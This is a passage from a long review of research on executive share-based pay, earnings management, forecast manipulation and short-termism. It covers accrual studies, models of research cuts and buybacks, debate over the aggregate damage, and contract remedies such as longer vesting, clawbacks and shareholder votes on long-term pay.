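Bergstresser and Philippon studied American companies from 1994 to 2000. They measured accruals as the gap between a company's earnings and its cash flow, relative to its assets. They counted gaps in either direction, because profit that a manager moves into one year has to come out of another. To measure incentives, they calculated how much a chief executive would gain if the share price rose by 1 percent, and divided this by the sum of that gain, his salary and his bonus. An executive with $50 million in shares and options and $1.5 million in salary and bonus would gain $500,000, so his ratio would be 25 percent, close to the average in the sample.

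Among companies with less than $1 billion in assets, accruals averaged 8.9 percent of assets. At these companies, accruals were larger by about 2 percent of assets when the executive had a high ratio (34.5 percent) than when the executive had a low one (8.3 percent). The link was weaker but still clear at bigger companies. Chief executives also exercised more options in years of very high accruals, a difference of about $220,000 at a company worth $1 billion.

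Large accruals can result from fast growth rather than manipulation. A fast-growing company has many customers who haven't paid yet, and it also tends to pay its executives in shares. Bergstresser and Philippon adjusted for growth prospects but acknowledged that they couldn't fully rule out this explanation.

Using a different measure, Burns and Kedia (2006) similarly found in *The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting* that companies were more likely to misreport when the value of the chief executive's options depended more on the share price. They found no such link for shares, salary or bonuses.

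Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2006), in *Is There a Link between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies that the SEC accused of fraud between 1996 and 2003 with two groups of companies it had not accused, and found no consistent link between equity incentives and fraud. An earlier draft seems to have found one. Compliance Week's *Link between executive comp and accounting fraud* reported that professors at the universities of Chicago, Michigan and North Carolina had studied 50 frauds and found that fraud became more likely as the proportion of pay that was stock-based rose.

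### How the choice of comparison changes the answer

Share-based pay can look harmful when it has no effect. Suppose 10 percent of large companies and 2 percent of small ones get into trouble over their accounts, however they pay their executives. Suppose also that 800 of 1,000 large companies pay executives heavily in shares, but only 200 of 1,000 small ones do. The 1,000 companies that pay heavily in shares will then have 84 cases (80 large and four small), and the other 1,000 will have 36. A researcher who ignored size would conclude that paying heavily in shares more than doubles the risk.

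Most researchers therefore pair each company accused of manipulation with a similar one that was not. But they usually match only on year, industry and size, and rely on a statistical model to adjust for everything else. If the model has the wrong form, the adjustment will be wrong.

Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010), in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, matched companies by pay instead. Using 19 characteristics, such as debt, risk and the make-up of the board, they estimated how strong each chief executive's equity incentives were likely to be. They then paired companies that had similar estimates but different actual incentives, which gave them 4,559 pairs from 2001 to 2005. Before matching, lawsuits and SEC actions were more common where incentives were stronger. After matching, there was no sign of harm, and a few comparisons pointed the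 other way. Where the two companies were one step apart on a five-step scale of incentives, those with stronger incentives had 119 accounting restatements in the following year and the others had 153. (A restatement is a correction of accounts that a company has already published.)

Matching companies on 19 characteristics doesn't rule out differences in others, so Armstrong and colleagues calculated how strongly an unmeasured characteristic would have to affect pay to overturn their findings. A fairly weak effect would overturn some of the restatement results. The most robust result was for SEC actions, which affected nine companies in the top fifth for incentives and 29 of their matched partners in the next fifth.

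The method also provides less evidence about extreme pay packages, because the two companies were only one step apart in 72 percent of the pairs and three or more steps apart in only 5 percent. The results also depend on the period. When Armstrong and colleagues rebuilt Erickson and colleagues' sample from earlier years, the most common statistical model again showed no link, but a model suited to matched data and their own method both linked the strongest incentives to more SEC actions. Their main period includes the aftermath of Enron and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which may have made manipulation riskier.

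### Pay that makes risk attractive

Some of the disagreement may come from treating all share-based pay alike. Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting*, point out that manipulation is risky. It raises the share price if it works, but companies lose an average of 38 percent of their market value after an SEC enforcement action.

Suppose a share costs $130. Manipulation will raise the price to $150 if nobody notices, but there is a one-in-three chance that it will be discovered and the price will fall to $80. An executive who owns shares gains $20 or loses $50 on each, so on average he loses about $3.33 per share. An executive who holds options to buy at $130 also gains $20 if the manipulation works, but loses nothing if the price falls, so on average he gains about $13.33 per option. These options therefore mostly encourage manipulation,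 while ordinary shares both encourage and discourage it.

The results fit this account. As in the earlier research, executives whose wealth rose more with the share price were more likely to misreport when the study used ordinary regressions, but not when it compared matched pairs. Executives whose wealth rose more with the *riskiness* of the shares were more likely to misreport with either method. Once the 2013 study controlled for this second incentive, the first no longer predicted misreporting. This would also explain why Burns and Kedia found a link for options but not for shares.

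An accounting change offers a better test of cause and effect. The rule that Ladika and Sautner used to study vesting also made option pay more expensive, and some companies cut it sharply while others did not. *Executive equity incentives and opportunistic manager behavior* (Nienhaus, 2022) found that the companies that cut option pay then engaged in less earnings management aimed at meeting forecasts. This suggests that options cause some earnings management, though the rule's effect on reported profits may again have played a part.

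### What detected cases leave out

Many accruals are honest accounting, and some restatements correct honest mistakes. *Accounting Restatements: Malfeasance and/or Optimal Incompetence?* used late filings and spelling errors in annual reports as signs of a weak accounting department. Companies with these signs restated more often. Incentives to misreport appeared less important once the paper controlled for these signs, even for restatements classed as fraud.

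SEC actions include fewer mistakes, but they cover only manipulation that somebody noticed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies with strong equity incentives manipulate their accounts, and so do 100 of 1,000 with weak incentives. If the authorities catch 30 manipulators in the first group, because those companies are better known, but only 10 in the second, strong incentives will seem to triple the rate of fraud. If well-rewarded executives are better at hiding what they do, the bias will be in the opposite direction. Nobody can tell from detected cases alone which is happening. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their 2010 study, like earlier ones, counts undetected manipulators as honest.

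Auditor quality may matter for a similar reason. In *CEO equity incentives and financial misreporting*, Jayaraman and Milbourn found that equity incentives were associated with misreporting only where the auditor had little expertise in the company's industry. Expert auditors may prevent manipulation, in which case a study of well-audited companies would find no link even if their executives were just as tempted to misreport.

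Detected cases are also a poor guide to ordinary manipulation. WorldCom's entries grew until they were hard to hide, but a company that moves $5 million forward once and then has a better year may never attract attention.

### Lowering the target

A lower forecast helps a company beat its target just as well as higher earnings do. Suppose analysts expect earnings of $1.00 a share and managers expect 95 cents. If the managers tell analysts to expect 95 cents, they have corrected a mistake, but if they hint at 93 cents, the company will probably beat its target by two cents after a disappointing year.

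In *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (2004), Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki found that analysts' forecasts often started too high and fell until companies could beat them. The pattern was strongest where the company or its insiders were about to sell shares. Bartov, Givoly and Hayn had found a possible benefit to companies in 2002. Among companies that did equally well over a quarter, those that beat the latest forecast had share returns almost 3 percent higher than those that missed it. This premium was smaller, but did not disappear, when a company had probably managed analysts' forecasts or its own earnings.

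Executives can also choose when to release news. *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months*, which Edmans and three co-authors published in 2018, found that companies released more news in months when the chief executive's equity vested, and less in the months just before and after. The increase came from positive news that companies were free to time. The share price rose temporarily, and chief executives sold soon afterwards. The news may all have been true and lawfully released, but investors who bought in those months paid slightly too much.

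More disclosure isn't necessarily a bad sign. *Managers' Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* cites one study in which equity incentives led managers to tell investors more, and another that suggests these incentives can lead managers to withhold bad news.

### Lowering the share price before an option grant

Executives usually want a high share price, but not on the day they receive options, because that day's price normally becomes the fixed price at which they can later buy the shares. Suppose an executive is due to receive 100,000 options when the shares are worth $130. If she announces some bad news early and holds back some good news, the price might be $125 on the day of the grant. When the price returns to $130, she has gained $500,000.

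In 2000, Aboody and Kasznik tested whether chief executives timed news around their option grants, using 2,039 grants at 572 companies with fixed grant schedules. Changes in share prices and analysts' forecasts were consistent with chief executives bringing bad news forward and delaying good news until after the grant. The companies' own earnings forecasts gave more direct evidence of the same pattern.

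The schedule matters because *backdating* can also make share prices appear to dip before a grant. Some companies picked an earlier day when the price had been low and pretended to have granted the options then. Backdating falsifies a document but doesn't change what investors believe. A company that grants options on a fixed date can't backdate them.

These results suggest that the same kind of executive raises expectations before selling shares and lowers them before receiving options, both of which her contract rewards. This pattern is hard to explain by optimism, which would lead executives to talk the company up all the time.

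### Writing for machines

Many investors now use software to read company filings. Simple programs count negative words, and a company that knows which words they count can avoid them. Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang studied this in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023). They estimated how much of each company's readership was automated, partly from the number of filings that machines downloaded.

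In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context. Before then, researchers had often used a general list from Harvard, which also counts words such as "tax" and "liability" as negative. Afterwards, companies with many machine readers cut their use of words on the new list relative to words that were negative only on the Harvard list. A general improvement in business, or a wish to sound more cheerful to human readers, would probably have reduced both kinds of word, so the change looks like a response to the machine readers. It is a mild form of signal-jamming, because once companies avoid the listed words, counting them reveals less about the business.

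Wording also seems to influence human analysts. Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, studied 35,203 transcripts of speeches that executives at 5,370 American companies gave when announcing annual results. He removed all the numbers from the speeches, then trained one model to predict analysts' next forecasts and another to predict the earnings companies later reported. Adding the language of the speeches to hundreds of financial measures typically reduced prediction error by 6 to 13 percent.

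Matera then had a language model rewrite the speeches to sound, for example, more optimistic or more uncertain, and compared the new predictions with the old ones. Optimistic language raised predicted forecasts more than predicted earnings, which suggests that analysts give it too much weight. Language about risk and uncertainty lowered predicted forecasts much less than predicted earnings, so analysts seem to give it too little weight. If so, an executive who sounds cheerful and also mentions the risks would leave analysts too hopeful without saying anything false.

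However, no analyst read the rewritten speeches. The results are predictions from models trained on past speeches and forecasts, and optimistic speeches may come from companies with good news that the financial measures missed. Comparing forecasts with later earnings reduces this problem, since such news should raise both, but it can't show how an analyst would respond to a changed speech.

Matera suggests that managers could use the same method to try out different ways of presenting the same results. Executives have usually had to wait for the share price to move to learn whether a speech influenced investors. With a good enough model of their audience, they could test dozens of drafts before the call.

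## Statistical evidence: earnings targets and the dispute over the total damage

If companies manage both their earnings and analysts' forecasts, they should rarely miss a target by a small amount. Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2025), in *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effects of Short-Termism*, compared the yearly profits of about 2,200 American companies with analysts' median forecasts. Profit matched the forecast or beat it by up to 0.05 percent of the company's assets in about 6 percent of cases, and fell short by up to the same margin in fewer than 2 percent. Without such management, the two percentages should be nearly equal.

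### Just meeting and just missing the forecast

Researchers can use this bunching to look for what companies do to reach their targets. Companies that narrowly meet a forecast should resemble those that narrowly miss it, so a sudden difference in research spending between them suggests that some companies cut research to meet the forecast. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, made this comparison for about 1,500 companies, mostly large, from 1990 to 2018.

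| | Companies that just met the forecast, compared with those that just missed |
|---|---|
| Growth in research spending | 4.4 percentage points lower |
| Growth in selling and administrative spending | 3.5 points lower |
| Growth in capital spending | No clear difference |
| Growth in patents over the next four years | 23 points lower |
| Pay of the chief executive and finance chief | 3.6% higher |
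| Chance that they leave in the following year | 2.8 points lower (the average is 12.3%) |

The pattern is consistent with accounting rules, under which companies deduct research spending from profit immediately but spread most capital spending over several years. Patents also fell, so companies were probably not just relabelling their research as something else.

Comparisons of this kind work best when nobody can choose which side of the line they fall on. If a university gives a scholarship to everyone who scores at least 70 in an exam, students who scored 69 and 70 are probably much alike, so the scholarship probably caused any later difference between them. Managers, however, can choose their side of an earnings target by cutting research.

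Suppose 100 companies are about to narrowly miss their forecasts and another 100 are about to narrowly meet theirs. Half of the first group cut their research growth by 10 percentage points and so meet their forecasts. Average research growth is then 3.3 points lower at the 150 companies that meet their forecasts than at the 50 that miss. This gap is smaller than the 10-point cut at the companies that made one, and larger than the average cut of 2.5 points across all 200 companies.

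The companies that cut research to meet a forecast may also be unusual. In Terry's model, companies with better prospects have larger research budgets and can trim them more easily, so they are overrepresented among those that just meet the forecast. Their sales and profits stay higher afterwards despite the cuts. Terry therefore treats the gap as a sign that managers respond to targets, and says it doesn't measure the effect of meeting one.

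A small gap wouldn't show that the damage is small, either. If managers could hardly predict their own profits, they might all cut research by 5 points to be safe. Companies on both sides of the line would then have cut equally, leaving no gap, even though the total cut would be twice as large as in the example.

### How pressure could raise company value and slow growth

To estimate the total effect, Terry built a model of the whole economy. It starts from Jensen's premise that managers like to spend shareholders' money, in this case on research, which brings them prestige and a bigger company. Let B(W) be the present value of the profits that W dollars of research will bring. Shareholders want the manager to spend until the last dollar adds a dollar of present value, so that B′(W) = 1. If he gets private satisfaction worth φ from each dollar he spends, he keeps spending until B′(W) = 1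 − φ, which is more than shareholders want.

Now suppose he loses θ if profit falls below analysts' forecast, and each extra dollar of research raises the chance of this by f. He then stops at

B′(W) = 1 − φ + θf.

If the board sets θ so that θf = φ, the two terms cancel and he spends the right amount. Analysts in the model know all this and forecast accordingly.

In the full model, managers know things about this year's profit that analysts don't, so a manager who sees that he is close to the target will cut research just enough to reach it. A harsher penalty for missing the target restrains overspending but causes more of these badly timed cuts, so boards choose a penalty that leaves some overspending. Terry set the model's parameters so that its simulated companies matched about 2,500 real companies from 2003 to 2018 on 12 statistics. He estimates that φ is about 9 cents per dollar and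 that the pressure to meet targets offsets about 2.4 cents of this on average. He also estimates that missing a target costs the manager as much as a one-time loss of 1.3 percent of the company's average profit before research costs.

Terry then removed the pressure from the model. The average company lost about 1.25 percent of its value, or $189 million, and the median company lost $34 million. But the economy's annual growth rate rose by 0.047 percentage points, from 2 percent to about 2.05 percent. Welfare rose by as much as it would if people could consume 1.1 percent more.

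Pressure to meet earnings targets can make companies more valuable but the country poorer, because a company doesn't collect all the benefits of its research. Other companies build on its discoveries, and customers often pay less for a new product than it is worth to them. Suppose a project costs $10 million, will earn the company $9.5 million in present value, and will bring $4 million of benefits to everyone else. A manager who enjoys research would fund it. If fear of missing the target stops him, shareholders gain $0.5 million and everyone else loses $4 million.

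Terry uses "short-termism" to mean the pressure itself. In the stricter sense, the badly timed cuts near the target are short-termism, but cancelling this project isn't, because the company is better off without it.

The estimated gain to shareholders depends heavily on the assumption that managers overspend. Boards in the model apply pressure only for that reason, so Terry can infer the amount of overspending from the bunching of profits. If the pressure came instead from investors who can't see what managers are doing, as in Stein's model, profits could bunch just as much and shareholders would lose. Terry's 2014 version of the study reached the opposite result, with pressure lowering company value by about 1 percent, mainly by making research budgets swing up and down. Even then, he mentioned that investors might gain on balance if managers were inclined to build empires. Both versions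 find a loss of growth, which makes that finding more dependable, though the later estimate is about half as large.

### Higher prices for customers

Research is a fairly visible investment. Errico and colleagues applied the same comparison to one of the hidden investments Stein described, the low prices a company charges to win customers it can profit from later. They found that markups (prices relative to costs) grew 1.36 percentage points more at companies that just met the forecast than at those that just missed. They also measured how positively executives talked about their customer base in calls with investors. Two years later, the executives' tone had worsened by almost 10 percent more at the companies that just met the forecast. As in Terry's comparison, managers can influence whether their company meets the forecast, and Errico and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and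 effect. Creative accounting might also make a markup look higher than it is.

Their model resembles Terry's, except that empire-building managers charge too little instead of spending too much on research. Pressure to meet forecasts raises the average company's markup by 20 basis points and its profits by 1.2 percent. Consumers pay higher prices, but they also own the companies, and the extra income outweighs the extra cost, so their welfare rises by 1.2 percent.

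| Estimated effect of pressure to meet forecasts | Company value | Growth per year | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terry, 2014 version | −1% | −0.1 points | −0.4% |
| Terry, published version | +1.25% | −0.047 points | −1.1% |
| The same, if managers know more than outsiders about project quality | +0.6% | −0.023 points | −0.6% |
| The same, with some research done by private companies | +1.1% | −0.039 points | −0.9% |
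| Errico and colleagues | Higher, by $13.7 million on average | Not estimated | +1.2% |

Adding the two welfare figures together would not show that the pressure is harmless, because both models are fitted to the same bunching of profits, and each attributes it to accounting and one kind of business decision. If managers use both kinds, each model probably exaggerates the effect of its own. The consumers' gain also depends on the assumption that households are alike, so that the people who pay the higher prices receive the profits too. Someone who owns no shares would only pay the higher prices. Errico and colleagues find that consumers are more likely to lose when customers are more sensitive to price.

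### Buybacks that lift earnings per share

Analysts usually forecast earnings per share, so a company can also reach its target by reducing the number of shares. Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2015), in *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases*, give the example of a company with a billion shares that is about to report $2.99 a share when analysts expect $3.00. It spends $600 million buying back 10 million shares at $60 each. It loses about $5 million in after-tax interest on that cash, but divides its earnings among 990 million shares and reports $3.01.

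For each company, the researchers calculated what earnings per share would have been without any buyback, then compared companies that would have just missed the forecast with those that would have just met it. This comparison is better because a company's decision to buy back shares doesn't change which group it belongs to. The chance of a buyback big enough to add at least a cent to earnings per share was around 3.5 percent for companies that would have just missed the forecast and under 1.5 percent for those that would have just met it.

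Over the following year, the companies under pressure to buy back shares reduced capital spending by about 10 percent of the average, jobs by 5 percent and research by 3 percent. The same pressure made little or no difference at companies that were short of money, which can't easily afford a large buyback, or at those that didn't mention earnings per share in the documents they send to shareholders before votes. This makes it likely that the buybacks caused the cuts.

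On average, though, Almeida and colleagues found no harm to shareholders. Investors reacted just as well when a company reached its target through a buyback as when it reached it without one. The reaction was 0.23 percent weaker if the company also cut investment, research or jobs in the same quarter, so investors may have noticed some of the damage.

Kaplan had argued that there was little evidence that short-termism hurt companies' long-term profits. It would not hurt them if companies under pressure dropped only their least valuable projects. Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues tested this with US census records of individual factories in *How Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?* (2023, published in a journal in 2026). They measured *total factor productivity*, the amount a company produces from given amounts of labour, equipment and materials. Over three years, it fell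 by about 1.3 percent at manufacturers that had been under pressure to buy back shares, compared with those that had not. A factory that would have produced $1 billion of goods would produce about $13 million less from the same inputs.

The companies bought less new machinery and information technology, and they cut investment at their good factories as much as at their bad ones, though in normal times they invested less in the bad ones. According to *The Cost of Being Short Term*, an account from SMU, the university of one of the researchers, cuts to supervisors and technical staff fell mainly on the most productive factories. Productivity fell only where chief executives' pay depended explicitly on earnings per share, which suggests that managers' incentives played a role. It also fell only at companies with more factories in states where unions tend to be stronger, perhaps because union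 rules may prevent a company from concentrating its cuts on its worst factory.

This answers Kaplan well for manufacturing, but the same method gives a very different result for research. In *Innovation Under Pressure*, Almeida, Fos and colleagues (2024) found that companies under pressure to buy back shares spent less on research but produced more patents, which other inventors cited more often and the stock market valued more highly. As Jensen would have predicted, the cuts came from companies that had been poor at turning research into patents, while those that had been good at it kept spending and moved into fields new to them.

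It also seems to contradict Terry's finding that patents fell at companies that just met their forecasts. Companies that cut research to reach the forecast are among those that just met it, so Terry's comparison picks out the cuts most likely to be opportunistic. Almeida and colleagues compared companies on either side of the forecast before any buyback, and found no sign that one group had cut research or managed its accruals more to reach it. Their comparison is better evidence of cause and effect, but only for pressure that companies meet by buying back shares. They suggest that research suffered less than manufacturing because research is easier to reorganise.

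### The case that the damage is small

Even if some companies cut good projects, the economy as a whole may suffer little. In *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (2020), the law professor Mark Roe set out the effects we should see if the stock market were crippling American investment, and argued that most of them are absent.

Capital spending in the United States has fallen since the 1970s relative to the size of the economy, but only about half as fast as in the rest of the developed world. If stock markets were making companies short-sighted, it should have fallen faster in the United States than in countries that rely less on stock markets. Buybacks rose after the 2008 financial crisis, but companies borrowed about as much as they spent on them, at very low interest rates, and ended up with more cash. Research spending, which should have suffered most, has grown faster than the economy.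 Sampson and Shi cite an increase in companies' research spending from $31 billion in 1980 to $297 billion in 2013. Investors also keep buying shares in companies that lose money, which would be odd if they cared only about this quarter's profit.

Roe also warns against generalizing from some companies to all. If a listed company abandons a good project, a private company or a start-up funded by venture capital may take it up. The listed company is worse off, but the economy may lose little or nothing. Roe doesn't deny that short-termism exists. In his Project Syndicate article *Is Stock-Market Short-Termism Really Behind Climate Change?*, he points out that few of the executives Graham and colleagues surveyed would make a large sacrifice for smoother earnings.

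This is a strong case against the claim that short-termism is ruining the economy, but a much weaker one against an effect of the size Terry estimates. If annual growth were 4.7 basis points lower for ten years, the economy would end up about half a percent smaller, which nobody could detect in a chart of national investment. Research can also rise tenfold and still be a few percent lower than it should be. Roe accepts that the figures could hide an effect, but replies that those who believe in it have to show where it is and that it is big.

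The international comparison covers capital spending, which earnings targets seem to affect less clearly than research spending. Roe's own figures for research spending relative to the size of the economy are mixed. It rose less in the rest of the developed world than in the United States if each country counts equally, but somewhat faster if bigger economies count for more.

Kaplan's evidence from high share prices doesn't count against Terry either, because pressure in Terry's model makes companies more valuable while it slows growth. Private companies also can't easily make up for all the lost research, since listed companies did 79 percent of research between 2003 and 2018. When Terry added private companies under no pressure to his model, the loss of growth fell only from 4.7 to 3.9 basis points. But he left out part of Roe's argument by fixing the proportion of private companies in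 advance, so new ones couldn't form to pursue what the listed ones had abandoned.

Roe and Terry may agree more than they seem to. Roe distinguishes problems of *when* a company pays from problems of *who* pays. A company that pollutes a river isn't being short-sighted if it will never have to pay for the damage, and giving its managers more freedom from shareholders wouldn't help. Much of the lost growth in Terry's model is a problem of the second kind, because the benefits of the missing research would have gone to other people. Both Roe and Terry see a case for public support for research.

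### Public and private companies

A more direct test compares listed companies with private ones, whose managers have no share price to worry about. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist found that listed companies invest less than private ones. Roe cites two working papers with contrary findings, one by Maksimovic, Phillips and Yang and one by Feldman and colleagues.

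The results could differ partly because companies choose whether to list. A company that sells shares to pay for a big expansion will invest heavily just after listing, and one that lists when its expansion is over will invest little. Shareholder pressure explains little of either pattern. American private companies also don't have to publish their accounts, so researchers know less about them.

Private companies also face pressure, as their answers to Graham and colleagues' survey showed. Terry adds that they may have internal targets or be preparing to go public. If public and private companies both cut good projects, a comparison between them will understate the problem.

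Even if private companies reliably spent more than public ones, that wouldn't show whether public companies were turning down good projects or private ones were wasting more. *Stock Market Short-Termism* (Roe, 2022) reviewed the wider research on whether stock markets make companies short-sighted and found no consensus.

### Do share prices discount the future too heavily?

Most of these studies examine whether managers are short-sighted, but investors might be too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022) defines a market as too short-term if it overweights immediate results and discounts long-term results too heavily.

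To test for this, researchers can add a factor x to the usual formula for the value of a share:

P = xD₁/(1 + r) + x²D₂/(1 + r)² + x³D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

If investors discount correctly, x is 1. If x is 0.95, they value a dividend due next year at 95 percent of what it is worth, one due in ten years at 60 percent, and one due in 30 years at 21 percent. Davies, Haldane and colleagues (2014) estimated that investors, mostly in Britain, discount the future by 5 to 10 percent more than they should. Sampson and Shi repeat the 2014 paper's example of a project that costs $60 and pays $10 a year. With normal discounting, the project pays for itself by the ninth year. With 5 percent extra discounting, it takes until the fifteenth year to pay for itself, and with 10 percent it never does.

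Sampson and Shi made similar estimates for individual American companies and found that investors discounted the future increasingly heavily from 1980 to 2013. Investors discounted it more at companies whose institutional investors traded often, and less at companies that paid their chief executives for long-term results.

Researchers cannot observe what dividends investors expect, so they have to use their own forecasts. Suppose investors expect a company to pay $100 in ten years and discount this correctly, but the researcher's forecast is $167. The price will look 40 percent too low for that payment, and the researcher will conclude that x is 0.95. Using too low a value for r has the same effect, so a rise in the return that investors require for bearing risk can look like impatience. Fama saw this obstacle in any test of whether prices are right. It may affect Sampson and Shi's results,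 because their measure rose after the internet bubble and the financial crisis, when investors had good reason to worry about risk.

Extra discounting of 5 percent a year is also hard to reconcile with founders' behavior. A company whose first profits are ten years away would sell for at most 60 percent of its value, so its owners would have good reason to stay private. Yet many companies list while losing money. Sampson and Shi also found that, on average, investors discounted the future less at companies that spent on research, so a manager who cuts research because he thinks investors dislike it may be mistaken.

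## Policy and contract changes: longer vesting and less frequent reports

Even if short-termism does only modest damage in total, a cheap way to reduce it would be worth having. Boards can make executives wait longer before selling their shares. Regulators can let companies report earnings less often, so that investors have fewer short-term figures to react to.

### What waiting does, and what it costs

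Suppose a share is worth $130 and an executive quietly cuts client service. The extra profit lifts the price to $135. Clients leave over the next three years, and the price falls to $124. If the executive can sell 10,000 shares at $135, she gains $50,000 from the cut. If she has to wait three years to sell them, she loses $60,000. The wait doesn't give investors any more information when she makes the cut, but it makes her pay depend on a price they set after clients have left.

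The vesting period has to be long enough for the harm from a short-sighted decision to show. A three-year period may not protect a research project that would have paid off in ten, unless investors notice sooner that it is missing. Benmelech and colleagues showed that longer vesting also does little against concealment that lasts many years.

Waiting also exposes the executive to luck. If chance events typically move a share price by 30 percent in a year, they will typically move it by about 67 percent over five years. An executive who dislikes risk will want higher pay, or the board will have to tie less of her pay to the shares. Bad luck can also leave her with little reason to work hard, as when she holds options to buy shares at $130 and the price falls to $60.

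Laux (2011), in *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*, showed that long vesting can encourage short-termism when the board may replace the chief executive early. Executives who lose their jobs often lose their unvested options too, so longer vesting gives them more reason to produce quick results that keep them in office. One remedy is to let departing executives keep their unvested shares, but have the shares vest on their original schedule. Stanley O'Neal's severance agreement with the bank Merrill Lynch did this.

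### An account that opens slowly

*Dynamic CEO Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, 2012) proposes a contract to deal with both luck and short-termism. The company puts the present value of the executive's expected future pay into an account, part in its own shares and part in cash. She can withdraw only a set percentage each year. The company continually rebalances the account so that shares remain a large enough proportion of it.

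They give the example of a chief executive who can skip a week's holiday to work on a project that would raise the company's value by 10 percent. The holiday is worth 6 percent of his pay to him, or $600,000 if he is paid $10 million, so he needs $6 million in shares for the work to be worth as much. If the share price then halves, he has $3 million in shares and $4 million in cash. The holiday is now worth $420,000 to him, but the work would bring him only $300,000. The account therefore spends $1.2 million of his cash on shares, which brings his holding to $4.2 million. Companies have sometimes restored incentives after a price fall by lowering the fixed price on executives' options, which rewards failure. With the account, the executive instead pays for the new shares himself.

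Slow withdrawals from the account deter short-termism, and they have to continue after the executive retires. Suppose she works for three years, lives for two more on what is left in the account, and cares equally about all five years. For every 1 percent that the shares return in her third year, the contract raises her pay by a third of a percent in each of years three, four and five. Now suppose she can make a decision that adds 0.8 points to the third year's return but takes 1 point off the fourth year's. If her pay doesn't depend on the fourth year's return, she gains 0.8 percent of a year's pay. To cancel that gain, the contract has to raise or lower her pay in each of years four and five by 0.4 percent for every point of the fourth year's return, so that the decision also loses her 0.8 percent. She should be able to withdraw everything only after enough time has passed for the slowest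 hidden cost to appear.

A manager's impatience makes the problem harder. If next year's pay is worth only 90 percent as much to her as this year's, a penalty next year no longer offsets an equal gain this year. Call this discount factor δ, and let Q be the gain in this year's return for each point lost next year. If Q is less than δ, short-termism is wasteful enough that her incentives while in office need not change. If Q is greater than δ, and each further year of delay multiplies the gain by Q again, her incentives have to grow by a factor of Q/δ every year. With Q at 0.95, they grow by 5.6 percent a year and are 63 percent stronger in her tenth year than in her first. She also bears more risk each year, and the company has to pay her for that.

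### How much short-termism to tolerate

Edmans and colleagues designed the contract to remove short-termism entirely. They argue that this is worthwhile because the benefit grows with the company's size, while the cost depends only on the executive's pay. At a company worth $14 billion, preventing a 1 percent loss saves $140 million, far more than most chief executives earn in a year.

Marinovic and Varas (2019), in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, found that shareholders do better by tolerating some short-termism. In their model, linking an executive's pay to this year's performance makes her work harder this year and discourages her from boosting earlier results at this year's expense, but it also tempts her to inflate this year's results. While she is in office, the company can offset that temptation by also linking her pay to later years. Pay linked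 to years after she retires doesn't make anyone work harder and exposes her to risk, so the company uses less of it than it would need to stop the inflation completely. Short-termism therefore gets worse in her last years in office. Marinovic and Varas cite a 1991 study by Dechow and Sloan, who argued that chief executives tend to cut research near the end of their tenure.

The two models differ on how harmful a little short-termism is. Edmans and colleagues assume that even the smallest amount destroys value. In Stein's model, the first dollar borrowed from next year's earnings does shareholders no harm, and the next few do very little. If Stein is right, stopping the last few dollars of borrowing is unlikely to justify exposing a retired executive to years of extra risk.

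Boards also get conflicting advice about vesting. Marinovic and Varas would speed it up after good performance and delay it after bad. Edmans and colleagues warn that faster vesting after good performance rewards an executive for inflating the share price and cashing out. The account they propose can sell shares after a price rise, but it keeps the money in case the rise is later reversed.

### Taking pay back

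A *clawback* lets a company recover pay it has already handed over, for example after correcting false accounts. The financial crisis of 2008 made the idea popular. Angelo Mozilo, who ran the mortgage lender Countrywide, sold more than $100 million of shares before the company collapsed. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann estimated that top managers took $1.4 billion out of the bank Bear Stearns and $1 billion out of Lehman Brothers between 2000 and 2008, in cash bonuses and share sales. These sums show how much executives could keep after shareholders had lost nearly everything, though they don't prove that short-term pay caused the failures.

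Edmans and colleagues prefer slow vesting to clawbacks because an account that vests slowly holds the money back automatically, whereas a clawback is costly to enforce and works only if the board decides to use it. A clawback triggered only by a correction to the financial statements would also miss an executive who raises profit by cancelling a good project, since her statements were accurate. Such a rule could push executives from accounting tricks towards real cuts. Finance chiefs interviewed by Graham and colleagues said that tighter scrutiny had this effect. A clawback triggered by any fall in the share price would cover the cancelled project, but it would also discourage executives from being honest about bad news.

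### Shareholder votes on long-term pay

Companies that pay executives over longer periods seem to manage their earnings less. *The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation* (Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues, 2012) found unusually high accruals at companies where executive pay vested quickly. But boards choose the vesting periods, so slower vesting may not be the cause.

Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, found a better comparison in shareholder votes. Between 1997 and 2012, shareholders of large American companies voted on 808 proposals to pay executives more in shares or options they couldn't sell soon, or through long-term incentive plans. Most failed badly, but 65 finished within five percentage points of the majority they needed. One at the telecoms company Lucent passed in 2005 with 50.1 percent, and whether such a proposal gets 50.1 or 49.9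 percent is nearly random.

Managers seem to have had less control over these votes than they have over meeting an earnings forecast. Flammer and Bansal found no unusual cluster of vote results just above or below the required majority. They also found that companies where proposals narrowly passed had not differed significantly beforehand from those where they narrowly failed.

On the day of the vote, shares returned 1.14 percent more where a proposal narrowly passed than where one narrowly failed. The table shows how the companies' results differed afterward, in percentage points.

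| Effect of narrowly passing | Year of the vote | One year later | Two to four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit relative to assets | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Operating profit relative to sales | −0.2 | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| Sales growth | −1.5 | +1.5 | +3.9 |
| Research spending relative to assets | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

We would expect this early dip followed by higher profits if managers had started investing in projects that take time to pay off. Companies that narrowly passed a proposal also filed about 3 percent more successful patent applications two to four years later. More of their patents drew on ideas new to the company, and more became either great successes or failures.

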